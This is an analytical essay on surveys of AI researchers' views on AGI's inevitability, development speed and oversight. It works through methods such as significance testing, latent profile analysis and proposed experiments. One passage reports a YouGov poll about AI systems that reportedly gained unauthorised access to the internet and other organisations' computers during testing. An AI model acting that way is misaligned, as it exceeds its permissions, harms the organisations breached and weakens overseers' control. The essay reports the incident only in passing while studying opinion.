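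The team could look for signs of self-selection by comparing early and late repliers. It sent two reminders, and people who reply only after the second are often more like non-respondents than early repliers are. If the link between believing AGI is inevitable and wanting it built fast is as strong among late repliers as among early ones, self-selection becomes a less plausible explanation. The paper does not report this comparison.

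Offering the questionnaire only in English probably distorted the sample less than one might expect, because the team recruited people who had written papers in English. It may still have put off researchers who can write a paper in English with help from co-authors but would rather not fill in a long questionnaire in a second language. The large share of university researchers need not create a correlation, but it means that the result mostly describes universities. If the correlation is stronger inside the leading companies, the UCL figures will understate it for the people who are closest to building AGI.

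### What a significance test can and cannot do

To compare worries between groups, O'Donovan and colleagues used a two-sample test of proportions, which divides the gap between two groups by the gap that chance would typically produce in samples of that size. In the example with the optimists, the gap is 16 points and chance would typically produce about 2.9, so the ratio is 5.5. A ratio above about 2 meets the usual standard, which is that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The invented result easily meets this standard even though belief has no effect on anyone's wish for speed, because the test can only make chance a less likely explanation.

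A gap of three or four points on speed would be statistically significant in a sample as large as UCL's, but it would be of little use to anyone choosing advisers or writing policy.

Running many tests also raises the risk of false positives. If a researcher makes 100 comparisons where no difference exists, about five will look significant at the 5% level. The UCL team chose five variables and had 51 categories of answers, which allows at least 255 comparisons. If the team made all 255 and no real differences existed, about 13 would look significant. The paper doesn't mention a correction for this. The strictest common correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which would give a threshold of about 0.02%.

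The gaps between believers and non-believers on existential risk, hype and privacy would remain statistically significant after that correction, but some of the paper's smaller findings would not. For instance, 9% of company researchers worried about jobs, compared with 7% of others, a difference only about twice what chance would typically produce. On speed, believers would have to be ahead by six or seven points to meet the stricter threshold. The team's description of that gap, "much more likely", suggests that it is at least that large.

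The test also treats respondents as independent of one another. Because the team invited all of a paper's authors, two colleagues with the same opinions may both have replied. With only about four usable replies for every 100 invitations, this can't have happened often enough to matter much.

### Wanting it first, and believing it later

Even if the correlation is real and no third factor explains it, wanting AGI may lead people to believe it is inevitable. A student who longs for AGI may choose AI research for that reason, spend her time with people who expect AGI and become sure of it herself. Someone who already wants to move fast may also find inevitability a convenient answer to critics. The experiments on rationalisation described earlier show that belief can produce approval, but they don't rule out the reverse.

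A survey that asks each person once can't show whether believing AGI is inevitable leads researchers to want it built fast or the wish leads to the belief, because both would give the same table. The second possibility would be more worrying for a government that wants a forecast, because the forecast would already be biased when officials received it. If the belief leads to the wish, officials can use the forecast and ignore the wish.

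The correlation may also have changed, because the survey came before reasoning models and two years of other advances and incidents. For example, 38% of believers and 20% of everyone else might have wanted AGI built fast at the time, which is consistent with the published totals. If progress then convinced two fifths of everyone else that AGI is inevitable, and nobody changed their mind about speed, support for speed among believers would fall to about 33%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 18 points to 13, because the new believers would be less likely to support speed than the original ones.

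That calculation assumes the new believers were typical of earlier non-believers. If the enthusiasts among those non-believers changed their minds first, the gap could stay the same or grow. Some of the original believers may also have turned against building AGI fast after seeing what the new systems could do. So although the 2024 result is good evidence about that year, it is a poor basis for saying how believers differ from other researchers today.

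### What a plain description is worth

O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results and call for more qualitative research. They use causal language when they say that ideas of AI's future "shape" present concerns, but they don't claim that belief in AGI makes researchers want fast development.

The correlation can be useful even without an explanation. Suppose a minister wants ten advisers on AI, and the invented figures are true, so that 38% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable want the fastest development, compared with 22% of those who don't. If she chooses all ten from the first group, she can expect about four to want the fastest development, compared with about two if she chooses from the second. She can expect more support for speed from the first group whether or not optimism explains both opinions. She would go wrong only if she tried to change her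 advisers' minds about speed by persuading them that AGI is avoidable.

This defence works well against objections based on confounding and reverse causation, but not against those based on acquiescence and self-selection. If believers seem keener on speed only because some people agreed with every statement, or because the keenest believers were most likely to reply, the minister's prediction will fail too.

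### Studies that could separate the explanations

The easiest improvement would be to run a regression on the data UCL already has. It would estimate how much more likely believers are to want speed than non-believers who are similar in factors such as employer, country, gender and education. The team could also include the number of unrelated statements each person agreed with, as a rough measure of acquiescence. If the gap shrank from, say, 18 points to 3, the third explanation would look strong. If the gap hardly changed, critics would have to suggest a factor the team had not measured.

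Studies of the public show how such an analysis might look. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey of 1,099 American adults to test whether trust in governments, trust in AI companies, trust in the technology and perceived risk each predict support for slowing AI down. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) measures support for AI's future development separately from the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks, so neither has to serve as a proxy for the other. Its scales for concerns and expected impacts each combine several questions, which reduces the effect of a careless answer to any one question.

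A single overall correlation could still mislead if the link differs between groups. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that among people who see AI mainly as a risk, attitudes to regulation were more political and concerns were tightly connected. Among people who see it mainly as an opportunity, support depended more on demographics and on their views of existing policy. Similarly, the link between believing AGI is inevitable and wanting it built fast may be strong among hopeful researchers but absent or reversed among fearful ones. A regression that assumed the same link for everyone would produce an average that fits neither group.

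A panel, which puts the same questions to the same people several times, could help show whether belief in AGI leads researchers to want speed or the reverse. If researchers who came to believe in AGI between 2024 and 2026 then became keener on speed, the belief probably came first, but if those who already wanted speed were more likely to become believers later, the wish for speed probably did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 524 machine-learning researchers, compares its results with those of a 2016 survey. Such comparisons show how opinion in the field has changed, but only a panel can show which individuals changed and in what order. Even then, a dramatic new model could change both opinions at once.

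A survey experiment would give stronger evidence. AI researchers would each read one of two short passages, assigned at random, arguing either that AGI will come whatever anyone does or that governments could prevent it. The passages would have to agree about everything else, including AGI's arrival date, benefits and dangers. Everyone would then say how fast AI should develop and who should oversee it. Random assignment would put roughly equal numbers of optimists and company employees in each group, so a difference in the answers would have to come from the passages.

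The closest precedent is a business study, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), in which Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt AI for hiring or lending. Some first read an opinion piece arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, a view the researchers call "AI fatalism". Others read one arguing that AI can be biased and still fairer than people, and a third group read nothing. The fatalistic piece lowered recommendations to adopt AI by 0.28 standard deviations, a modest effect, while the other piece raised them by 0.19.

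The claim here was that a *fault* in AI is inevitable, so the result can't show how people would react to the inevitability of AGI. It does suggest that their reaction will depend on whether they regard the inevitable thing as good or bad. A secondary result, found in some of the analyses, was that managers who had read the fatalistic piece were less likely to click to see how the existing human process performed. This resembles the "discursive closure" that social scientists associate with talk of inevitability.

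Experiments on AI researchers are also feasible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) included one in a survey of researchers and the public. It asked both groups to imagine that their employer's largest AI model had conscious experiences, varied whether the company had safeguards, and measured support for the project.

Several recent experiments have varied what the public reads or hears about AI, but none described here varies whether AGI seems inevitable. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people videos on whether technology replaces workers or makes them more productive, then measure their views on policies including AI regulation. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer, since it advises communicators to move away from stories of "inevitable harms". Its methods supplement lists experimental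 surveys among the evidence, but the advice concerns how to build public understanding, not whether researchers want speed. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied whether AGI seems inevitable to AI researchers.

An experiment that shows researchers passages about inevitability should ask about optimism first, so that the passages can't influence the answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, does this by first asking whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and how predictable its consequences are. The experiment should also check whether the passages changed anyone's belief in inevitability. People who have thought about AGI for years may not change their minds after one paragraph, and if they don't, unchanged support for speed wouldn't show whether the belief affects it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point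 difference in support for speed, the experiment would need about 1,350 researchers in each group. The UCL survey had enough respondents for three such groups.

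## Whether other surveys link expecting AGI with speed and optimism

Under the first explanation, the belief that AGI is coming is part of a single outlook that also favours speed and expert control, so researchers who hold this belief should want AI sooner than their colleagues do and expect it to turn out well. Under the second, expecting AGI is a reason for caution, so many of them should want it later.

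Of the four most relevant surveys, only UCL's included a question about whether AGI is inevitable. AI Impacts asked researchers for a date for AGI, which can serve as a rough substitute. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked whether scaling up current methods is likely to produce AGI. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) studied how AI scientists see the risks and benefits of AI, so their study covers optimism but not forecasts.

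The AI Impacts survey is the most useful of the three because it covered dates, consequences and speed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023. All had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, a stricter requirement than UCL's. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The figures below come from the 2023 survey, so they predate reasoning models.

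### Using a date as a substitute for inevitability

AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of 1,714 respondents was a 10% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Respondents had to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption" and to consider whether HLMI would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The forecasts therefore fit the conditional reading of inevitability, and even under that assumption most of the probabilities are well short of certainty. Two researchers could both answer "2040" even if one believes nobody can prevent HLMI and the other believes a treaty could.

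The dates also depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked for them. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. AI Impacts also asked 774 people when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, even though this sounds like nearly the same event as HLMI.

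Suppose an analyst labelled everyone who gave a 50% date before 2050 as "expecting AGI soon" and checked whether they wanted faster progress. Her groups would depend partly on which question format people received. Because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, this would tend to hide a real link between early dates and a wish for speed rather than create a false one. She could avoid the problem by comparing only people who received the same format.

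Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a year, which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. These respondents are perhaps the closest match in the survey to UCL's non-believers. But someone who answers "never" probably doubts that HLMI is possible, whereas a UCL respondent could also disagree that AGI is inevitable because people might choose not to build it.

### The speed that would make researchers most hopeful

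AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", telling them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The survey had 2,778 participants, but this question has only 675 answers because each person received a random selection of the questions. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from the percentages.

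| Preferred rate of progress | Share | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 32 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 202 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 182 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 154 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 105 |

In total, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% preferred slower. The difference of 3.7 points is about what chance would typically produce in a sample this size, so we can't say which side is larger among AI researchers in general. But more than three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower", and chance is very unlikely to explain that difference.

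This question avoids two problems with UCL's statement that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Respondents choose a speed instead of agreeing or disagreeing, so a tendency to agree with statements doesn't affect their answers. Any change in speed would also apply to every project, so respondents have no reason to choose "faster" merely to keep their own country or company ahead. These differences may partly explain why only 15.6% chose "much faster" while 29% of UCL's respondents supported the fastest possible development, though the two surveys also sampled different people.

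A weakness of the question is that it covers what would make people hopeful, not what anyone should do. A researcher might feel best about slow progress and still oppose any law to bring it about. "Current speed" was also a fast option in October 2023, after a year in which OpenAI released GPT-4 and its rivals released several chatbots, so someone who chose it was hardly asking for restraint.

Grace and colleagues don't break the answers down by when respondents expected HLMI or how much they worried about it, and we can't work out that breakdown from the totals. If we divided the respondents into a half with earlier dates and a half with later ones, support for faster progress in the earlier half could be anywhere from zero to about 77%. For example, the total would be the same if 47% of the earlier half and 29% of the later half wanted faster progress, or the reverse.

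AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could make the comparison. If it assigned the two questions independently, about 415 people answered both. Chance would typically produce a gap of nearly five percentage points between two halves of that group, so the comparison could easily miss a true difference of less than about ten points. A comparison with people's hopes and fears would be somewhat more precise, because almost everyone answered the question about HLMI's consequences.

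### Hopes and fears about HLMI

UCL asked about the benefits and risks of AI as a whole, so respondents may not have had AGI in mind. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity.

| Effect of HLMI | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than today | 10% | 23% |
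| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these net optimists, or about a third of all respondents, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) remark that such views are too complex for a single scale from optimism to pessimism. They also found that one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or higher.

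Grace and colleagues review other surveys, one of which found similar optimism. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end", and 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic. But in a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

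Respondents who were optimistic about HLMI did not always want it sooner. AI Impacts chose at random who received the question on speed, so those 675 people should resemble the whole sample. If 68% of them were net optimists and 38% preferred faster progress, then at least 30% were optimists who did not prefer it, or more than four in ten of the optimists. The true share is probably higher, because some pessimists will have chosen "faster" too.

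A researcher can consistently want both faster progress and more emphasis on safety, for example if she expects safety research to keep up. In answer to another question, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does. If the people who answered this question and the one about speed were alike, at least a fifth of those who preferred faster progress also wanted more emphasis on safety.

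AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This resembles the deficit model, although the question didn't specify whose concerns it meant. Yet 58% of the whole sample gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the 671 were typical of the whole sample, at least one respondent in eight had a serious concern about AI while thinking that such concerns come largely from misunderstanding.

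### Whether earlier dates go with more hope

AI Impacts has repeated many of its questions, so we can check whether researchers as a group became more hopeful when they began to expect HLMI sooner.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

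Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, but the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved. Over the following year, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, while the median probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes stayed the same. The mean probabilities of both extremes fell slightly, with the mean for an extremely bad outcome dropping from 14% to 9%. Researchers therefore became somewhat less fearful on average as they came to expect HLMI much sooner, but not more hopeful of an extremely good outcome.

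These comparisons are between different groups of people, and AI Impacts invited researchers from more venues in 2023 than before. This probably didn't matter much, because people who had published at the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest. A bigger limitation is that some researchers may have become more excited as the date approached while others became more frightened, and the averages could hide this.

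Regional differences suggest a link, but a complicated one, because the group that expected HLMI soonest was both more hopeful and more worried. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% among those who studied in North America, and they gave less weight to outcomes that were bad on balance. But on separate questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, their median was 10%, compared with 5% for people educated in Europe or North America.

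This also matters for the third explanation, because it suggests that region could be a confounder, linked both to when people expect HLMI and to how good they expect it to be.

Researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI might be another useful group, but the paper's evidence on them is contradictory. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. Those two groups together include about 1,000 people who gave that answer. But by the paper's own totals, only about 1,030 people in the *whole* sample gave such an outcome a chance of 10% or more, which would leave fewer than 30 among the remaining 970 or so. In another table, the median is 5% both for those who had thought more and for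 those who had thought less. It is safer not to rely on the 71% figure.

### The dispute over AI Impacts' methods

The survey has attracted a lot of criticism, much of it about whether it encourages alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from the perspective of people who fear AI will end humanity. He objected in particular that some questions made respondents assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

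He is right that we can't treat the answers as evidence that respondents expect HLMI. But the assumption helps us compare believers with sceptics, because both groups judge the same scenario. Without it, a sceptic might give a low probability to an extremely good outcome because he doubts that HLMI will ever exist, and we would mistake his doubt for pessimism.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it, what the AI could do or when that AI would exist. This is a fair criticism of the extinction probabilities, since respondents may have imagined very different events. It applies less to the question on speed, which describes no catastrophe and offers two slower and two faster options.

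Other critics suspect the organisation's motives. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to human survival. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt said some people in AI resent the movement's influence over the field's agenda. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that beliefs within AI Impacts are more varied than people think. She also argued that whether researchers worry about extinction deserves at least one survey, though such a survey shouldn't replace work on other risks.

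If the questions or the funding did push answers towards alarm, the survey would understate how many researchers want faster progress and how many expect good outcomes. Support for speed could then be greater than 38%, so the first explanation remains possible. But we still wouldn't know whether the extra support would come from people who expect HLMI soon.

To avoid attracting only people with strong opinions, Grace and colleagues described the topic vaguely in the invitation, as the future of AI progress, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In a pilot, people offered money were much more likely to reply, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The response rate was 15%, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the questionnaire.

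They also used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who hadn't, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspects that such surveys attract more junior people, and the citation figure supports this.

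However, the answers varied little with seniority. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with 20 or more years in their field.

Only 10% of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and 8% about when such machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that few respondents treat the future of AI as an ideological cause. That is reasonable, although people can hold firm views on subjects they haven't thought about much.

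These checks are more thorough than anything UCL reports about its own sample, but they can't rule out every bias. Researchers of the same age, country and seniority may differ in how eager they are to slow AI down, which public records wouldn't show. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who attend them might well be less keen on speed, and they might also be more sceptical about AGI, in which case including them could strengthen the link between expecting AGI and favouring speed.

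### AAAI's survey on AGI and whether to pursue it

AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research included a survey of 475 people, mostly about the direction of the field. The survey found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with UCL's finding that 51% thought AGI inevitable, because a researcher can think that AGI will need new methods and that somebody is bound to find them. If the two samples held the same views, more than half of the people who called AGI inevitable would also have to doubt that scaling is enough.

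So the 76% isn't a count of researchers who don't expect AGI. The responses also predate much of the progress of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed some researchers' minds about how far current methods can go.

AAAI also asked respondents to choose between two priorities, and 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% chose pursuing AGI directly. The wording somewhat favors the first option, because few people would say they want systems with an unacceptable balance. A researcher who wants AGI soon might also choose that option, assuming the two priorities are compatible. Still, the result suggests that most researchers don't regard AGI as a goal that overrides the others.

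In answer to a further question, 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until full safety and control mechanisms exist. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them put an acceptable balance first and also opposed a halt. Opposing a halt therefore doesn't necessarily mean wanting to go as fast as possible. A researcher who favours a slower pace may still oppose this halt because they doubt that "full" control of any technology will ever exist.

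Most respondents (82%) thought that AGI systems should be publicly owned even if private organisations develop them. On the same assumption, more than half wanted AGI research to continue and also wanted the public to own the result. The first explanation doesn't fit this well, because it implies that people who want the research to continue would be content to leave the technology with the companies that build it. But AAAI's published totals don't show whether those who thought AGI was near answered differently from the rest.

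### Researchers who see high risks and high benefits

AI Impacts found that many optimists also fear catastrophe, which raises the question of how to classify them. Bao, Calice and Brossard used latent profile analysis to group 2,352 AI scientists by their views. The group they call ambivalent, which saw both high risks and high benefits, made up 40.9% of the sample.

Latent profile analysis starts from the assumption that a sample mixes several hidden groups, or profiles, each with its own typical pattern of answers. In its simplest form, the model for a person's ratings of risk and benefit is

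f(risk, benefit) = π₁f₁(risk, benefit) + π₂f₂(risk, benefit) + … + πₖfₖ(risk, benefit)

Here *k* is the number of profiles, each π is the share of people in one profile, and each *f* describes how the ratings in that profile spread around their averages. A computer searches for the shares and averages that make the answers most probable, then calculates how likely each person is to belong to each profile. Analysts usually repeat this with two profiles, three and so on, and choose a number that fits the data well without adding profiles that mean little.

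Three invented scientists, who rate benefits and risks from 1 to 5, show why this is better than subtracting one rating from the other.

| | Benefits | Risks | Benefits minus risks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ambivalent | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

An ambivalent scientist can be quite sure that AI will bring both great benefits and great dangers, while an indifferent one thinks it will hardly matter. Subtraction gives them the same score, though they might well also differ on whether AGI is coming.

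The method sorts people into groups even when their opinions vary smoothly, much as one could divide a population into "short", "medium" and "tall". The 40.9% therefore depends partly on how many profiles the analysts chose and where the boundaries fell. Even so, a group this large is hard to dismiss, and the result agrees with what AI Impacts found by asking for probabilities.

Ambivalence among researchers also helps explain why optimism is a poor guide to preferences about speed. Someone who expects both large benefits and large risks has a reason to want the benefits soon and a reason to wait. They must weigh the harm of delay against what the extra time would achieve, and two people with identical ratings could reach opposite conclusions.

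### Speed and net benefit taken separately

None of these three surveys tests UCL's finding that researchers who think AGI is inevitable are more likely to want it built fast, so it still lacks an independent check on a comparable scale. Field's much smaller survey linked wanting AGI to beliefs about what it would be like, not to thinking it inevitable. The two larger surveys do show how much researchers differ overall. About 80% of those who answered AI Impacts' question chose the current speed or an adjacent option, and most of AAAI's respondents wanted neither a halt nor a direct push for AGI. The link UCL found is therefore probably a difference of degree in a field where few people want either extreme.

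The evidence on net benefit is stronger. Suppose we again divide AI Impacts' respondents into an earlier and a later half by their HLMI dates. Overall, 68% were net optimists, so if no more than half of the earlier group were, at least 86% of the later group would have to be. Nothing in the survey suggests that people with later dates were so much more hopeful, and some of the regional differences suggest the opposite. Most researchers who expect HLMI relatively soon therefore probably expect it to do more good than harm. But so do most of their colleagues, and the median probability of an extremely good outcome did not rise when the field's forecast moved 13 years earlier.

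## Whom researchers and the public want to oversee AI

If the first explanation is right, researchers who think AGI is inevitable should want companies and scientists to oversee it. If the second is right, many of them should want outsiders to check what the companies do. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know whom researchers would trust with AI, and whether those who trust companies are also the most enthusiastic about the technology.

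### Two meanings of "responsible"

People who say a company should be "responsible" for AI may mean that it should regulate the safety of its own AI or that it should answer for any harm. Answering for harm requires a court or regulator with power over the company.

In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of researchers would hold the creators of an AI system responsible for its real-world effects. At least a third of those who called AGI inevitable must have agreed, because the other researchers made up only 49% of the sample.

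If those believers meant that creators should govern themselves, then the wishes of at least a third of believers roughly match the first explanation. If they meant that creators should answer for the harm they cause, then at least a third want someone outside the company to have power over it, which fits the second explanation better. The two readings also have different implications for speed, because a company in charge of its own tests can shorten them to beat a rival, whereas one that must pay for any damage has a reason to test for longer.

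Many of the respondents created AI themselves, so some may have been accepting a professional duty to think about the consequences of their work, without any view on who should supervise the industry.

In an August 2026 poll, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible when AI systems reportedly gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during testing. A majority (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had breached.

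YouGov also asked which rules should exist to prevent such incidents:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---:|
| Legal liability for companies whose AI causes damage | 64% |
| Stricter government regulation of testing | 61% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 42% |
| Industry self-regulation and voluntary codes | 24% |

Even if all of the 24% who favoured self-regulation were among the 56% who held the company most responsible, another 32% of the public held it most responsible and did not favour self-regulation. So at least 57% of those who held the company most responsible did not want it to regulate itself. The poll followed alarming news, which may have raised support for outside rules, but the gap between 56% and 24% is hard to explain by the news alone.

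The Ada Lovelace Institute used wording closer to UCL's in its survey of late 2024. It asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, and an independent regulator and the companies developing AI were chosen by 58% each. The report's summary can give the impression that 58% chose the two together, but the detailed results list them separately. People could evidently pick more than one answer, and at least 16% picked both. People aged 18 to 44 preferred the companies, while people over 55 preferred a regulator.

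In the same survey of the British public, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. At least 46% of respondents must therefore have named the companies and also wanted outsiders to have this power. That is about eight in ten of those who named the companies, so most of them did not want companies simply to supervise themselves. The survey also found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier. Half felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% felt that they did.

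Researchers may use the word differently from the public. Still, a majority of UCL's respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and people who think that are unlikely to want companies to answer only to themselves. I suspect most of the two thirds meant something closer to liability.

### Whom machine-learning researchers trusted in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and her colleagues asked researchers whom they trust, a question that avoids the word "responsible". In September and October 2019, they emailed 3,030 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents had to suppose that an organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, then rate how far they would trust it to act in the public's best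 interests, from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust").

Each researcher rated five organisations chosen at random, so most averages are based on only 100 to 130 answers, or about 50 for researchers working in the United States. The public's scores come from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which asked a similar question about confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI.

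| Organisation | All researchers | Researchers in the US | US public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations | 2.08 | 1.96 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 1.91 | not asked |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.59 | not comparable |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
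| DeepMind | 1.37 | 1.37 | not asked |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The Partnership on AI is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. OpenAI has no comparable public score because the earlier survey used it only as an example of a non-profit, which it was at the time.

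Researchers trusted scientific associations most, and much more than the public did. They trusted research organisations modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, almost as much.

Their trust in companies was much more limited. Researchers working in the United States trusted the five American companies that both groups rated by name (Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon) about as much as the public did, despite knowing more about AI. The researchers' average score was 1.12 and the public's was 1.13. The paper's averages for all technology companies, 0.98 from researchers and 1.33 from the public, exaggerate the difference between the groups. The researchers' average includes three Chinese firms, which scored between 0.50 and 0.69, while the public rated the general phrase "tech companies".

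Researchers in the United States trusted some companies more than their own government, which is the best evidence that they prefer companies as overseers. OpenAI scored 1.59 and Microsoft 1.56, against 1.11 for the US government, and chance is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. But they trusted the United Nations and the European Union, which can make binding law, more than any company, so they didn't distrust public authority in general. Their low trust in the US military (0.73, compared with 1.56 from the public) suggests that they were judging particular institutions.

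The list had no independent regulator and no committee that included citizens, so we can't tell whether researchers would have trusted scientists more than either. Researchers may also trust an organisation without wanting it to be in charge. For example, they may think a scientific association would act in good faith but could never make Google obey.

A question about publishing research came closer to measuring whether researchers want to govern themselves. Zhang and her colleagues described a "pre-publication review", in which the lead and senior authors spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work and can decide to hold parts back. 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should do this. The review is a form of expert control, since insiders would make the decision, and respondents who wanted AI safety to have a higher priority were more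 likely to support it. Under the first explanation, we would expect support for expert control to go with enthusiasm about AI, but here it went with concern.

Researchers gave these answers seven years ago, three years before ChatGPT was released and soon after OpenAI stopped being a purely non-profit organisation. The scores are therefore better evidence of how researchers ranked types of institution than of how much they trust any of these companies today.

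### Whether people who trust companies are keener on AI

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether trust in companies goes with enthusiasm for AI among AI researchers. Zhang and Dafoe (2020) tested this among the American public in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, using the 2018 survey that supplied the public scores above. They expected the two to go together, based on earlier work on other technologies. For example, people who trust scientists and regulators tend to be more accepting of genetically modified food, and Americans with less confidence in the leaders of the nanotechnology industry see nanotechnology as riskier.

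They used regression to check whether people's trust in an institution predicted their support for developing AI, after allowing for demographic differences. They measured support on a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly oppose") to 2 ("strongly support"), and confidence on a scale from 0 to 3. These are the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

| Type of institution | Confidence in it to develop AI | Confidence in it to manage AI |
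|---|---:|---:|
| Companies | −0.02 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.02) |
| International bodies | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| US government | −0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |

None of the coefficients is distinguishable from zero, and Zhang and Dafoe conclude that no type of institutional trust predicts support for AI. If we read the coefficient for companies developing AI as the change in support for each step up in confidence, its plausible range is about −0.08 to +0.04. Going from no confidence in companies to a great deal takes three steps, so even at the top of the range this would raise support by only 0.12 on a scale that spans four points.

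That effect is smaller than we would expect if the two attitudes went together. The first explanation depends on people who are enthusiastic about AI being willing to leave it to the companies, but here people who trusted companies were hardly keener on AI than people who didn't. Someone can support AI because of what it may do for medicine and still think Facebook should have nothing to do with it.

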